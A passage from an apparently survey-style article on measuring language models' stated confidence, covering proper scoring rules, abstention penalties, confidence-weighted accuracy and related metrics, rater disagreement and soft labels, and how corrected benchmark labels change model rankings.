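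This is a proper score with three possible reports. If the models in the running example choose their levels by these cut-offs, A gets the full 15 marks, B gets 10 and C gets 6. B picks level 1 for comments 3 and 4, so it loses no marks for its miss, while C loses 6 for its miss. The scheme is easy to explain and requires only a choice between three levels, but it scores confidences of 0.81 and 0.99 the same. If a model rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on nearly every answer, most of its answers would be at level 3.

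### Penalties for wrong answers

Another way to score confidence is to let the model abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold chosen by the examiner. For a model with confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t). Multiplying by 1 − t gives c − t, so answering raises the expected score only when c is above t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer has the same effect.

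School tests with "negative marking" usually set a much lower threshold. With n options, they deduct 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer, which makes the threshold 1/n. On a four-option question that is 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right, so a student who can rule out one option should guess. With two labels the threshold is 50%, and a model's confidence in its preferred label is never below that, so an examiner who wants a moderation model to send unclear comments to a human needs a higher threshold.

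The next table gives the total points on the five comments if each model answers whenever its confidence is above t.

| Threshold | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5 | 2 | −5 |

The score at a single threshold depends only on which side of it the confidence falls. Tan and colleagues prove that combining the scores at all thresholds gives a proper score, as long as no threshold has a negative weight. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the combined score is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the Brier-based reward with the extra point for correctness. One can therefore think of that reward as a weighted average over tests with different penalties, in which lower penalties count for more.

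Penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues credit a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should refuse to decide, and several national exams have deducted points for wrong answers. What Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed was to print the rule in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence was above t, and would give the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". (The 2025 paper pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 article.)

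They argued that ordinary benchmarks lead models to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark every answer as either right or wrong, so "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer most of the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score higher, at −0.05 points per question against −0.56 for o4-mini. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes a similar case and recommends publishing the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers separately, along with ECE and the Brier score. Publishing the shares lets readers apply whatever penalty suits their own use.

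A published penalty also makes the test fairer. If models aren't told the penalty, a cautious one and a bold one might differ only in their guesses about what the examiner wanted. The benefit depends on models adjusting to the rule when they are told it.

### Whether models follow an announced rule

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in the prompt. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At the two highest thresholds, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

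Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less adjustment. Their test, RiskEval, gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models were told these scores in advance. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence. The ten models still answered almost everything, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test on which they were mostly wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

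Wang and colleagues then calculated the threshold themselves and discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below it, rather than letting the models decide whether to answer. This raised the score of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam when the penalty was 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to −0.004. The stated confidence evidently contained information that the models hadn't used. But every score was still below 0, the score for abstaining on every question, because the models were too confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 largely because its average stated confidence was only 0.51, so the rule discarded most of its answers.

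Confidence does play a part in models' decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models it tested, even after accounting for a separate measure of confidence. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can abstain on the questions it is least sure of and still fail to abstain on more questions when the penalty goes up.

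The wording of the instructions often matters more than the size of the penalty. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was the only good response. They then tested each model on questions it had consistently answered correctly before the change. When the prompt warned that all the options might be wrong, GPT-5-mini still chose one on about 13% of these questions, whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. When the prompt gave the penalty without the warning, the rate was 23.5%. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the warning cut the rate from 31% to 9%.

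Kim and Jung's result on penalties is weaker evidence than it appears. A right answer was worth 4 points in their main set-up. If that stayed fixed, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.5 to 2 moved the break-even confidence only from 11% to 33%. At any of these penalties, a model that was 50% confident in a remaining option should have chosen it, and one that identified all the options as wrong should have abstained.

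*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a wider range of thresholds on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention had little room to rise because the models already abstained on 93% of questions at 0.5. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise, but the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the rule.

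Better prompts help somewhat. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined an announced scoring rule with a request for stated confidence and a short list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. On questions about obscure facts, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 56%. It was still answering too often, because less than 65% of its remaining answers were right. For this model, ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number of the most confident ones did slightly better.

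Training may eventually solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to adapt to the target in the prompt, after an earlier method failed to make them behave differently for different targets. The studies above also used models that are no longer the strongest available, many of them small.

For now, a researcher who wants to measure confidence should probably ask for a probability on every item and apply the thresholds afterwards, because a score based on the model's own abstentions also measures how well it follows the rule. But an external threshold needs good calibration, which doesn't always transfer. When Moon adjusted the models' P(True) scores using one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to a more obscure set, the result was worse than abstaining on everything.

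### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Some scores treat "I don't know" as an option that can receive part of the probability. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) compares two models that both give the right answer a probability of 0.40. The first puts 0.59 on wrong answers and 0.01 on "I don't know", and the second puts 0.21 on wrong answers and 0.39 on "I don't know". A score based only on the right answer's probability is the same for both, although the second model is less likely to mislead anyone.

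Burns's distributional correctness score takes the probability of the right answer, subtracts the total probability of the wrong ones, and multiplies the result by one minus the probability of "I don't know". The first model gets (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and the second gets (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to +1 for certainty in the right one, and full abstention gets 0. An evaluator can also give wrong answers more weight. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, for example, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence.

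Burns adapted 12 benchmarks to this score and ran six models on them. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below 0. The highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, from a model with an accuracy of 0.68 on that benchmark.

The score is not proper, and Burns doesn't present it as a way to obtain calibrated probabilities. With equal weights, a model maximises its expected score by putting all of its probability on an answer if it is more than 50% sure of it, and on "I don't know" if it is less sure. The reported probabilities therefore don't show how sure the model was.

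This makes the score a poor fit for tasks with two labels, where a model is always at least 50% sure of one of them. On the five comments, with no "I don't know" option, it gives A 0.96, B 0.52 and C 0.58. C ranks above B because it gained more by being certain on the four comments it got right than it lost on the one it got wrong. The Brier and log scores rank B above C.

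## Accuracy, F1 and AUC weighted by confidence

Confidence-weighted accuracy (cwA) is a smaller departure from ordinary accuracy than the Brier or log score. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, define it as the share of a model's total confidence that falls on correct answers:

cwA = (sum of confidence on correct answers) / (sum of all confidence).

In the running example, model B's confidences on the five comments are 0.95, 0.85, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95, which add up to 3.90. B got only comment 3 wrong, so its correct answers account for 3.35 of that total, and its cwA is 3.35/3.90, or 0.859. Model C's confidence is 0.98 on every answer, so its answers all count equally and its cwA equals its accuracy, 0.800. Model A made no errors, so its cwA is 1.0.

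The difference between cwA and accuracy depends on whether confidence and correctness go together. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average of confidence times correctness equals the covariance of the two plus the product of their averages, which are mean confidence and accuracy. Dividing by mean confidence gives

cwA = accuracy + covariance / mean confidence.

B's confidence and correctness have a covariance of 0.046. Dividing this by its mean confidence of 0.78 gives 0.059, the amount by which its confidence-weighted accuracy exceeds its unweighted accuracy of 0.8. C's weighted and unweighted accuracy are equal because its confidence never varies.

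Equivalently, the odds of cwA, cwA/(1 − cwA), are the odds of accuracy multiplied by the ratio of mean confidence on right answers to mean confidence on wrong ones. With two labels, confidence runs from 0.5 to 1, so that ratio is between 1/2 and 2. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 must therefore have a cwA between 0.667 and 0.889.

In practice the gain is often much smaller. For a perfectly calibrated model, the covariance equals the variance of its confidence, so a narrow range of confidences produces little gain. In simulations by Martin-Maroto and colleagues, calibrated confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 raised the score from an accuracy of 0.50 to a cwA of 0.67. When the confidences ran only from 0.8 to 1, the score rose from 0.900 to 0.904. For a language model that reports a confidence of "9 out of 10" for nearly everything, cwA is therefore almost equal to accuracy.

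### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

A confusion matrix counts how often a model gave each label to items of each true category. The weighted version adds up the confidences in each cell instead of counting the answers. The table shows the weighted version for B and C, whose unweighted counts are identical.

| | Count (B and C) | B, weighted | C, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, labelled toxic | 2 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
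| Toxic, labelled not toxic | 1 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Not toxic, labelled toxic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not toxic, labelled not toxic | 2 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| **Precision** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Recall** | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.667 |
| **F1** | 0.800 | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Precision is the share of comments the model labelled toxic that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic comments that the model labelled toxic, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Any other metric computed from the four cells of the confusion matrix also has a weighted version.

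B's low confidence on comment 3 reduces that comment's weight, so missing it lowers B's weighted recall less than C's. But if a platform follows only the labels, comment 3 stays up with either model, and B's lower confidence makes no difference. Weighted recall is informative only if somebody acts on low confidence, for example by reviewing those comments.

AUC, also called AUROC, can be weighted too. Here it is the chance that the model gives a random toxic comment a higher probability than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. B has a perfect AUC of 1.0, because even comment 3, at 0.45, is above both harmless comments. C's is 0.833. The weighted version (cwAUC) draws each comment with a probability proportional to the model's confidence in its label. Weighting changes neither figure, since B orders every pair correctly and C's weights are all equal. If B had given comment 3 a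 probability of 0.35, below comment 4's 0.40, its AUC would have fallen to 0.833 but its cwAUC only to 0.897, because B was least sure about those two comments.

Unlike ordinary AUC, cwAUC changes when the scores are rescaled, even if their order stays the same. Martin-Maroto and colleagues present this as a way to measure what calibration adds. But a higher cwAUC doesn't mean the confidences are accurate, and they acknowledge that neither cwAUC nor cwA can detect the risk from overconfidence.

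### Why cwA is not a proper score

Halving every confidence halves both the numerator and the denominator, so cwA stays the same. Two models with the same accuracy therefore have the same cwA if one states 0.9 confidence for every answer and the other states 0.45, although at most one of them can be calibrated.

A model can also raise its expected cwA by misreporting. Suppose it believes that its answer to item i has a probability pᵢ of being right, and it reports a confidence of cᵢ. Its expected cwA is

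(c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … ),

which is a weighted average of the pᵢ, with the reported confidences as the weights. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. The model should therefore put all its confidence on its safest item and report 0 for the rest. This is why cwA is not proper.

If B's confidences are its actual subjective probabilities, reporting them unchanged gives an expected cwA of 0.818. Reporting 0 for every comment except comment 1 would raise this to 0.95. Requiring confidence to be at least 0.5 reduces the gain from misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. B would then get its highest expected cwA, 0.831, by reporting 1.0 on comments 1, 2 and 5 and 0.5 on the other two.

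### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Because cwA can't detect overconfidence, Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair it with a second measure, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR). CSR is the sum of 1/(1 − confidence) over all errors, divided by the number of items. C's error at 0.98 adds 50 to the sum, so its CSR is 50/5, or 10. B's error at 0.55 adds 2.2, for a CSR of 0.44.

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1. An answer with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c and adds 1/(1 − c) when it is wrong, so each item adds 1 on average. Values above 1 suggest overconfidence. The name comes from reading the value as a ratio of sample sizes. At 0.98 confidence, a calibrated model would make one error in every 50 answers on average. C made one in 5, so a calibrated model would need a dataset ten times as large to be expected to make the same number of errors.

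Five answers are too few to conclude that C is miscalibrated, however. Martin-Maroto and colleagues turn the CSR into a "risk probability" by assuming that its random variation follows a normal distribution. For C this gives 99.8%, which would mean that a calibrated model does this badly only once in 500 tests. But the exact chance that a calibrated model makes at least one error in five answers at 0.98 confidence is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about one in ten. Martin-Maroto and colleagues say they have not studied the normal approximation in detail for small samples.

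Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out. A model that is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9 and always right at 0.5 has a CSR of 1 if it uses the two levels equally often.

The CSR is undefined when a model's stated confidence is 100%, which is the most awkward problem in applying it to language models. The researcher has to cap the confidence just below 100%, and the choice of cap can determine the result.

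### Tests on simulated and real data

Martin-Maroto and colleagues first tested the CSR on simulated answers. They combined ten distributions of confidence with eight relationships between confidence and accuracy and ran each combination 100 times, with 1,000 items per run. The risk probability averaged at least 87% in every combination designed to be overconfident and at most 42% when confidence was perfectly calibrated.

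The CSR was much less reliable when most confidences were close to 1, as they often are for language models. In one such set of simulations, with perfect calibration and 100 items per run, it averaged 0.48 instead of 1. An error at extreme confidence adds a very large amount to the ratio, but a calibrated model makes such errors so rarely that most small samples contain none.

They then used fifteen real datasets. Most were tables of data, such as people's incomes or the chemistry of wines, and two were sets of images. Every classifier used XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, so none of these tests involved a language model. For each dataset, they compared XGBoost's raw confidence with two rescaled versions, one from Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to held-out examples, and one from isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps. The table gives averages over all fifteen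 datasets.

| Confidence | Accuracy | cwA | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.855 | 0.876 | 1.12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.90 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.855 | 0.884 | 326,166 |

Isotonic regression had the highest cwA and by far the worst CSR. It assigns its top step a confidence of exactly 1 if all the held-out examples on that step happen to be correct, but some later answers on the step were wrong. Such errors are a fault, but the size of the CSR mostly reflects the cap on confidence, which was 0.00000001 below 1. On a breast cancer dataset with 114 test items, the CSR was 2.6 million, which is what three errors at the cap would give. With a cap of 0.999, the same errors would have given a CSR of 26.

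The breast cancer data are also an exception to the paper's statement that cwA was higher than accuracy in all cases. After isotonic regression, cwA (0.9732) was lower than accuracy (0.9737) because the errors were among the most confident answers.

Rescaling a model's confidence can by itself change its cwA by as much as a modest gap between two models. On the income dataset, isotonic regression raised cwA from 0.870 to 0.893 while accuracy stayed at 0.841. Anyone comparing two models by cwA should therefore rescale both in the same way or rescale neither.

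### Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy

Other researchers have combined confidence and correctness differently, and whether B or C scores higher depends on the measure. The table gives the three example models' scores on three of these measures. Higher is better on all three.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
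| Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy, threshold 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Harmonic Mean of Rewards | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Confidence-aware accuracy with abstention | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The first score, from *Trust, or Don't Predict* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2025), ignores every answer whose confidence c is below a threshold t. Each remaining answer gets a weight of (c − t)/(1 − t), which rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at full confidence. The score is the total weight of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, divided by the number of answers kept.

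With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, this is the same as Burns's score without an "I don't know" option, and it ranks C above B for the same reason. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reverses the order, because it excludes B's error but not C's. The score is therefore better suited to a platform that has already fixed its threshold than to a general ranking of models.

This measure is not proper either. As with Burns's score, a model gains by stating 1.0 for any answer it is more than 50% sure of. Shahnazari and colleagues describe the measure as a penalty for overconfidence, but in their own simulations the overconfident model usually scored higher. They compared a model that gave its errors lower confidence than its right answers with an "overconfident" one that gave every answer 0.9 or more. The two had nearly the same accuracy, 0.938 and 0.943 respectively. At a threshold of 0.5 the overconfident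 model scored 0.797 and the other 0.731, and the overconfident model also scored higher at five of the six higher thresholds in their tables. Yet only the first model's confidence was much use for finding errors. Keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 raised its accuracy to 0.976 but did not change the overconfident model's.

Their other tests used image classifiers, not language models. They also propose a variant that drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes exaggerating confidence even less risky.

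### The Harmonic Mean of Rewards

*Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Sakai, 2024) proposed scoring the two faults separately and then combining the scores. One reward is the mean confidence on right answers, and the other is 1 minus the mean confidence on wrong answers. The Harmonic Mean of Rewards (HMR) is twice their product divided by their sum, so a model needs both rewards to be high to get a high HMR. C gets 0.98 for its right answers but only 0.02 for its wrong one, so its HMR is 0.04.

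The two are kept apart because fixing one fault can cause the other. In *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems*, Sakai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that users can't rely on a system's correct answers if it has no confidence in them.

Sakai set out three requirements for a score. Lowering the confidence of a right answer must not improve it, raising the confidence of a wrong answer must not improve it, and doing both must make it worse. HMR meets all three requirements, and ECE meets none. The Brier score fails in Sakai's counterexample, which has six categories, but meets all three requirements when there are only two labels. With two labels, cwA also meets them, even though it rewards dishonest reporting.

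HMR also rewards dishonest reporting. On a long test, a model might have a 90% chance of being right on half of the items and a 60% chance on the rest. Its HMR is about 0.47 if it reports confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, but about 0.69 if it reports 1 and 0 instead.

Unlike the previous measure, HMR has been used on language models. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) applied it to models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. In one set of results, HMR was only 0.13 to 0.27. The models' average confidence was above 0.9 on right answers but also at least 0.84 on wrong ones.

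The R2C2 shared task also uses HMR. Its systems search a collection of texts about films, answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. In *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026) report that their best entry ranked 6th of 25 by accuracy, at 0.92, but 13th by HMR, at 0.49. Half of the entries with a high HMR had low accuracy, in some cases around 50%. HMR doesn't measure how many answers are right, so a system that gets half of its answers wrong has a perfect HMR if it states a confidence of 0 for the wrong answers and 1 for the right ones.

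Knafou and colleagues suggest multiplying HMR by accuracy, which moves their entry up to 7th. They also wrote new rules for computing confidence from the same records, which would have raised HMR to 0.70 and accuracy to 0.94. They based these rules partly on an analysis of the entry's errors, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. HMR is also noisy for accurate systems. An accuracy of 0.9219 corresponds to 59 right answers out of 64, so half of the score would depend on the confidence of five wrong answers.

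### Confidence-aware accuracy with abstention

The last design gives a correct answer a score equal to the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention 0.25. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) used it to test whether models can tell what is visible in a photograph, such as whether a sign is readable. Wrong answers score 0 at any confidence so that a model can't gain points by giving them with low confidence.

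The rule prevents that trick but encourages models to overstate their confidence. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, its expected score is p × c. This rises with c, so a model scores best by stating 1.0 every time. C beats B on the five comments because it gains points for its extra confidence on the four right answers and loses none for its confidence on the wrong one.

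Abstaining doesn't help on the scored items either. Each has only two possible correct labels, so a model that answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 scores at least 0.5 on average. If it instead reports its actual probability p of being correct, its expected score is p², which is never below 0.25.

Tripathi tested nine models on 300 items each. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the items it answered, 0.851, but it abstained on 78 and came fourth with a score of 0.622. GPT-4o came first with a score of 0.769. Its accuracy on answered items was slightly lower, at 0.831, but it abstained on only 16. Abstaining as often as GPT-5 did might be valuable in a system for blind users, but it lowers the score.

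The score also barely reflects how informative a model's confidence is. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got −0.11 on a separate measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is chance level, but their confidence-aware scores were close, at 0.760 and 0.747.

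## What counts as correct when people disagree

The scores so far have mostly compared models with majority labels, which is misleading for confidence when raters are divided. Suppose raters split 60/40 in favour of "toxic" on every comment in a dataset, and a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 each time. The model's probabilities match the split exactly, and its label always matches the majority. Its accuracy is therefore 1.0, but its average confidence is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4, which would usually be read as severe underconfidence. The model could reduce its ECE to 0 only by reporting a probability of 1.0 for every comment, which would misrepresent the raters.

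Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) generalize the argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They imagine a classifier that gives the raters' vote shares on every item as its probabilities. It always picks the majority label, so its ECE is one minus the average majority share. On the five comments in the running example, its ECE is 0.18, the same as that of model C, which is confidently wrong about comment 3. Model A has an ECE of only 0.02, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the raters' divisions.

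Baan and colleagues checked this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On about 1,500 of its items, the vote-reporting classifier had an accuracy of 1.00 and an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.74 and 0.14 for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The dataset's makers had picked items on which at most three of five earlier raters agreed, so the problem would be much smaller on a dataset with mostly unanimous votes.

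Predicting the majority label is a different task from predicting one rater's label, so a defender of majority labels could argue that a model should report a confidence of 1.0 instead of 0.6. But the right confidence for a majority label depends on the number of raters. If 60% of a large population would call a comment toxic, one random rater calls it toxic with a probability of 0.6, a majority of five raters with a probability of 0.68, and a majority of 101 with a probability of 0.98. A model therefore can't be calibrated on such a dataset unless it is given the number of raters or learns it from examples.

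### Comparing the model with the votes

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the votes on each item. The first is the difference in entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the categories. It shows whether the model is as uncertain as the raters, but a model that gives 0.4 when the raters' share is 0.6 still scores perfectly. The second is the proportion of items on which the model ranks the categories in the same order as the raters. With two labels, this is accuracy. The third and strictest, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. With two labels, it is the gap between the model's probability and the raters' share, which averages 0.18 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.22 for C.

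Measuring error on each item can reveal problems that an aggregate calibration score misses. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, fewer items were very far off, but fewer were also almost exactly right. Forecasts built from a random 20 of the 100 votes came far closer to the full vote than the model did before or after scaling.

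DistCE is not a proper scoring rule when there are few raters, although Baan and colleagues describe it as one. Suppose a model estimates that 90% of people would call a comment toxic, and the dataset has five votes per comment. The chance that all five say "toxic" is 0.59, so the model minimizes its expected distance by reporting 1.0 instead of 0.9. With a single vote, DistCE is the same as the distance score from the section on scoring rules, which rewards exaggeration.

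Squaring the difference between the model's probability and the share of raters who chose the label solves this, because the model then scores best on average by reporting the share it expects, however many people vote. The soft-label Brier score is the average of these squared differences. The table compares it with the ordinary Brier score.

| Brier score against | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
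| Majority labels | 0.0004 | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| Shares of raters | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.098 |

B overtakes A, even though A has perfect accuracy. Nearly all of A's loss comes from comments 3 and 4, where the raters disagreed. C is last on both scores.

The same reversal occurs with real models. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained several versions of a small language model on ChaosNLI. The version trained on majority labels and the version trained on the full distribution of votes had nearly equal accuracy (0.769 and 0.778). The majority-label version had the better ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but the vote-trained version had the better soft-label Brier score, summed over three categories (0.079 against 0.118).

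Large language models' probabilities also partly reflect how people vote. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B classified news sentences and social media comments by giving a probability for each category. In all six pairings of model and dataset, these probabilities were closer to the human votes than the model's single label was. But a model can get closer to divided votes by giving less extreme probabilities on every item. Kohli produced that effect by mixing every training label with an even split between the categories, which did not help the model identify the items that divided people.

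### How many raters a soft label needs

Like the ordinary Brier score, the soft-label version equals calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. The only change is that each group's share of toxic comments is replaced by the average share of raters who called its comments toxic. For model C, the score is 0.059 − 0.091 + 0.130 = 0.098.

The uncertainty term is the variance of the raters' shares across items, so Kohli's description of it as irreducible human disagreement is misleading. The term would be 0 if raters split 60/40 on every comment, and a perfect forecaster can cancel it completely through resolution. Disagreement within an item matters when an evaluator scores the model against each individual vote. If a share s of raters call a comment toxic, this adds s(1 − s) to the Brier score for that comment. The addition averages 0.114 over the five comments and is the same for every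 model, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

On ChaosNLI, training on labels mixed with an even split cut the calibration term from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution at about 0.16. Training on the votes cut the calibration term to 0.005 and raised resolution to 0.171, so that model was also better at telling items apart.

The number of raters matters because a vote is a sample. A model that predicts the true share s exactly still has an expected score of s(1 − s)/n when n people vote. For a comment with a true share of 0.6, that is 0.048 with five raters, 0.024 with ten and 0.0024 with 100. If the shares in the running example were the true ones and ten new people rated each comment, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.011 on average. B's 0.006 is below that, so with ten raters and five comments, B is indistinguishable from a perfect forecaster.

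This noise adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so it doesn't favour any of them, but it makes small differences between models harder to trust. An evaluator with at least two votes per item can estimate that amount as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share and n is the number of votes, and subtract it from the score.

Identifying which items divide raters takes more votes than the three to five that most benchmarks collect. When Kohli drew small samples from the 100 votes on each item, the entropy of the sample correlated with the entropy of the full vote at 0.44 for three raters, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. Kohli also varied the number of votes per training item. Ten votes gave 91% of the possible improvement in matching the human distribution, but twenty gave 89% of the possible improvement in identifying divided items. These two percentages apply to training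 data, since the test labels always used all 100 votes.

### When the label is a mistake

Soft labels don't help if the recorded answer is wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra, which stated its probabilities, on HaluEval. The task in this benchmark is to judge whether a supplied passage supports an answer. After an audit of 240 answers, they replaced 28 of the labels and rescored the same predictions.

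| Labels | Judge | Accuracy | Brier | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Jev | 87.5% | 0.176 | 0.413 | 0.070 |
| Original | GPT-6 | 86.7% | 0.245 | 0.524 | 0.123 |
| Corrected | Jev | 95.8% | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.017 |
| Corrected | GPT-6 | 98.3% | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.010 |

The original labels favour Jev on every measure and the corrected labels favour GPT-6. (These Brier scores are sums over both categories, which doubles them.)

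On 24 of the 28 answers, both judges had disagreed with the original label. Correcting those labels raises both judges' accuracy by the same amount, but it improves GPT-6's Brier score and log loss more because GPT-6 was generally more confident. Across the full set of 3,000 HaluEval answers, its confidence was at least 0.9 on 2,883, compared with 2,491 for Jev. Wrong labels therefore affect confidence-based scores more than accuracy, and the penalty is largest for a judge that is confident and right. On the other four answers, only Jev had agreed with the original label, and correcting those labels reversed the two judges' ranking on accuracy.

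The audit covered only the 36 answers on which at least one judge disagreed with the label, plus six controls, so it would usually miss a wrong label that both judges had accepted. One team member relabelled them without seeing the original labels, a language model gave a second opinion, and an author decided the three cases on which they differed. After the corrections, the comparison rests on ten errors by Jev and four by GPT-6. This is good evidence that the scores are fragile, but much weaker evidence that GPT-6 is the better-calibrated judge.

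### Categories that are too fine

In HaluEval, the passage usually settles the answer. Labels are harder to correct in word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. In one correction, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) changes the label for the phrase "the past week" from a period of seven days starting on Sunday to any period of seven days, a difference most readers would never notice.

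Philippov and colleagues scored the same predictions on 4,861 items against three successive sets of labels: the originals, a 2022 revision and their own. They then merged closely related senses and scored the predictions again. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | Original | 2022 labels | 2026 labels | 2026, merged senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 93.4 |
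| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 98.7 |

A different system scores highest in each of the first three columns. The differences between the three general models are too small to be reliable, but SANDWiCH, a specialised system, drops from first place to ten points behind.

The method of correction could have favoured language models because a label could change only if GPT-5.5's answers differed from it. Three lexicographers reviewed the 363 items on which at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label, and a new label needed the support of two lexicographers. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the 2026 labels, almost as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8, so the gain isn't just a result of GPT-5.5's role in selecting the items. The models could still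 share tendencies that a random audit would expose.

The lexicographers agreed only moderately on the reviewed items, with a kappa of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging senses raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy. Groupings made by other researchers had the same effect, so the result doesn't depend on which senses Philippov and colleagues chose to merge.

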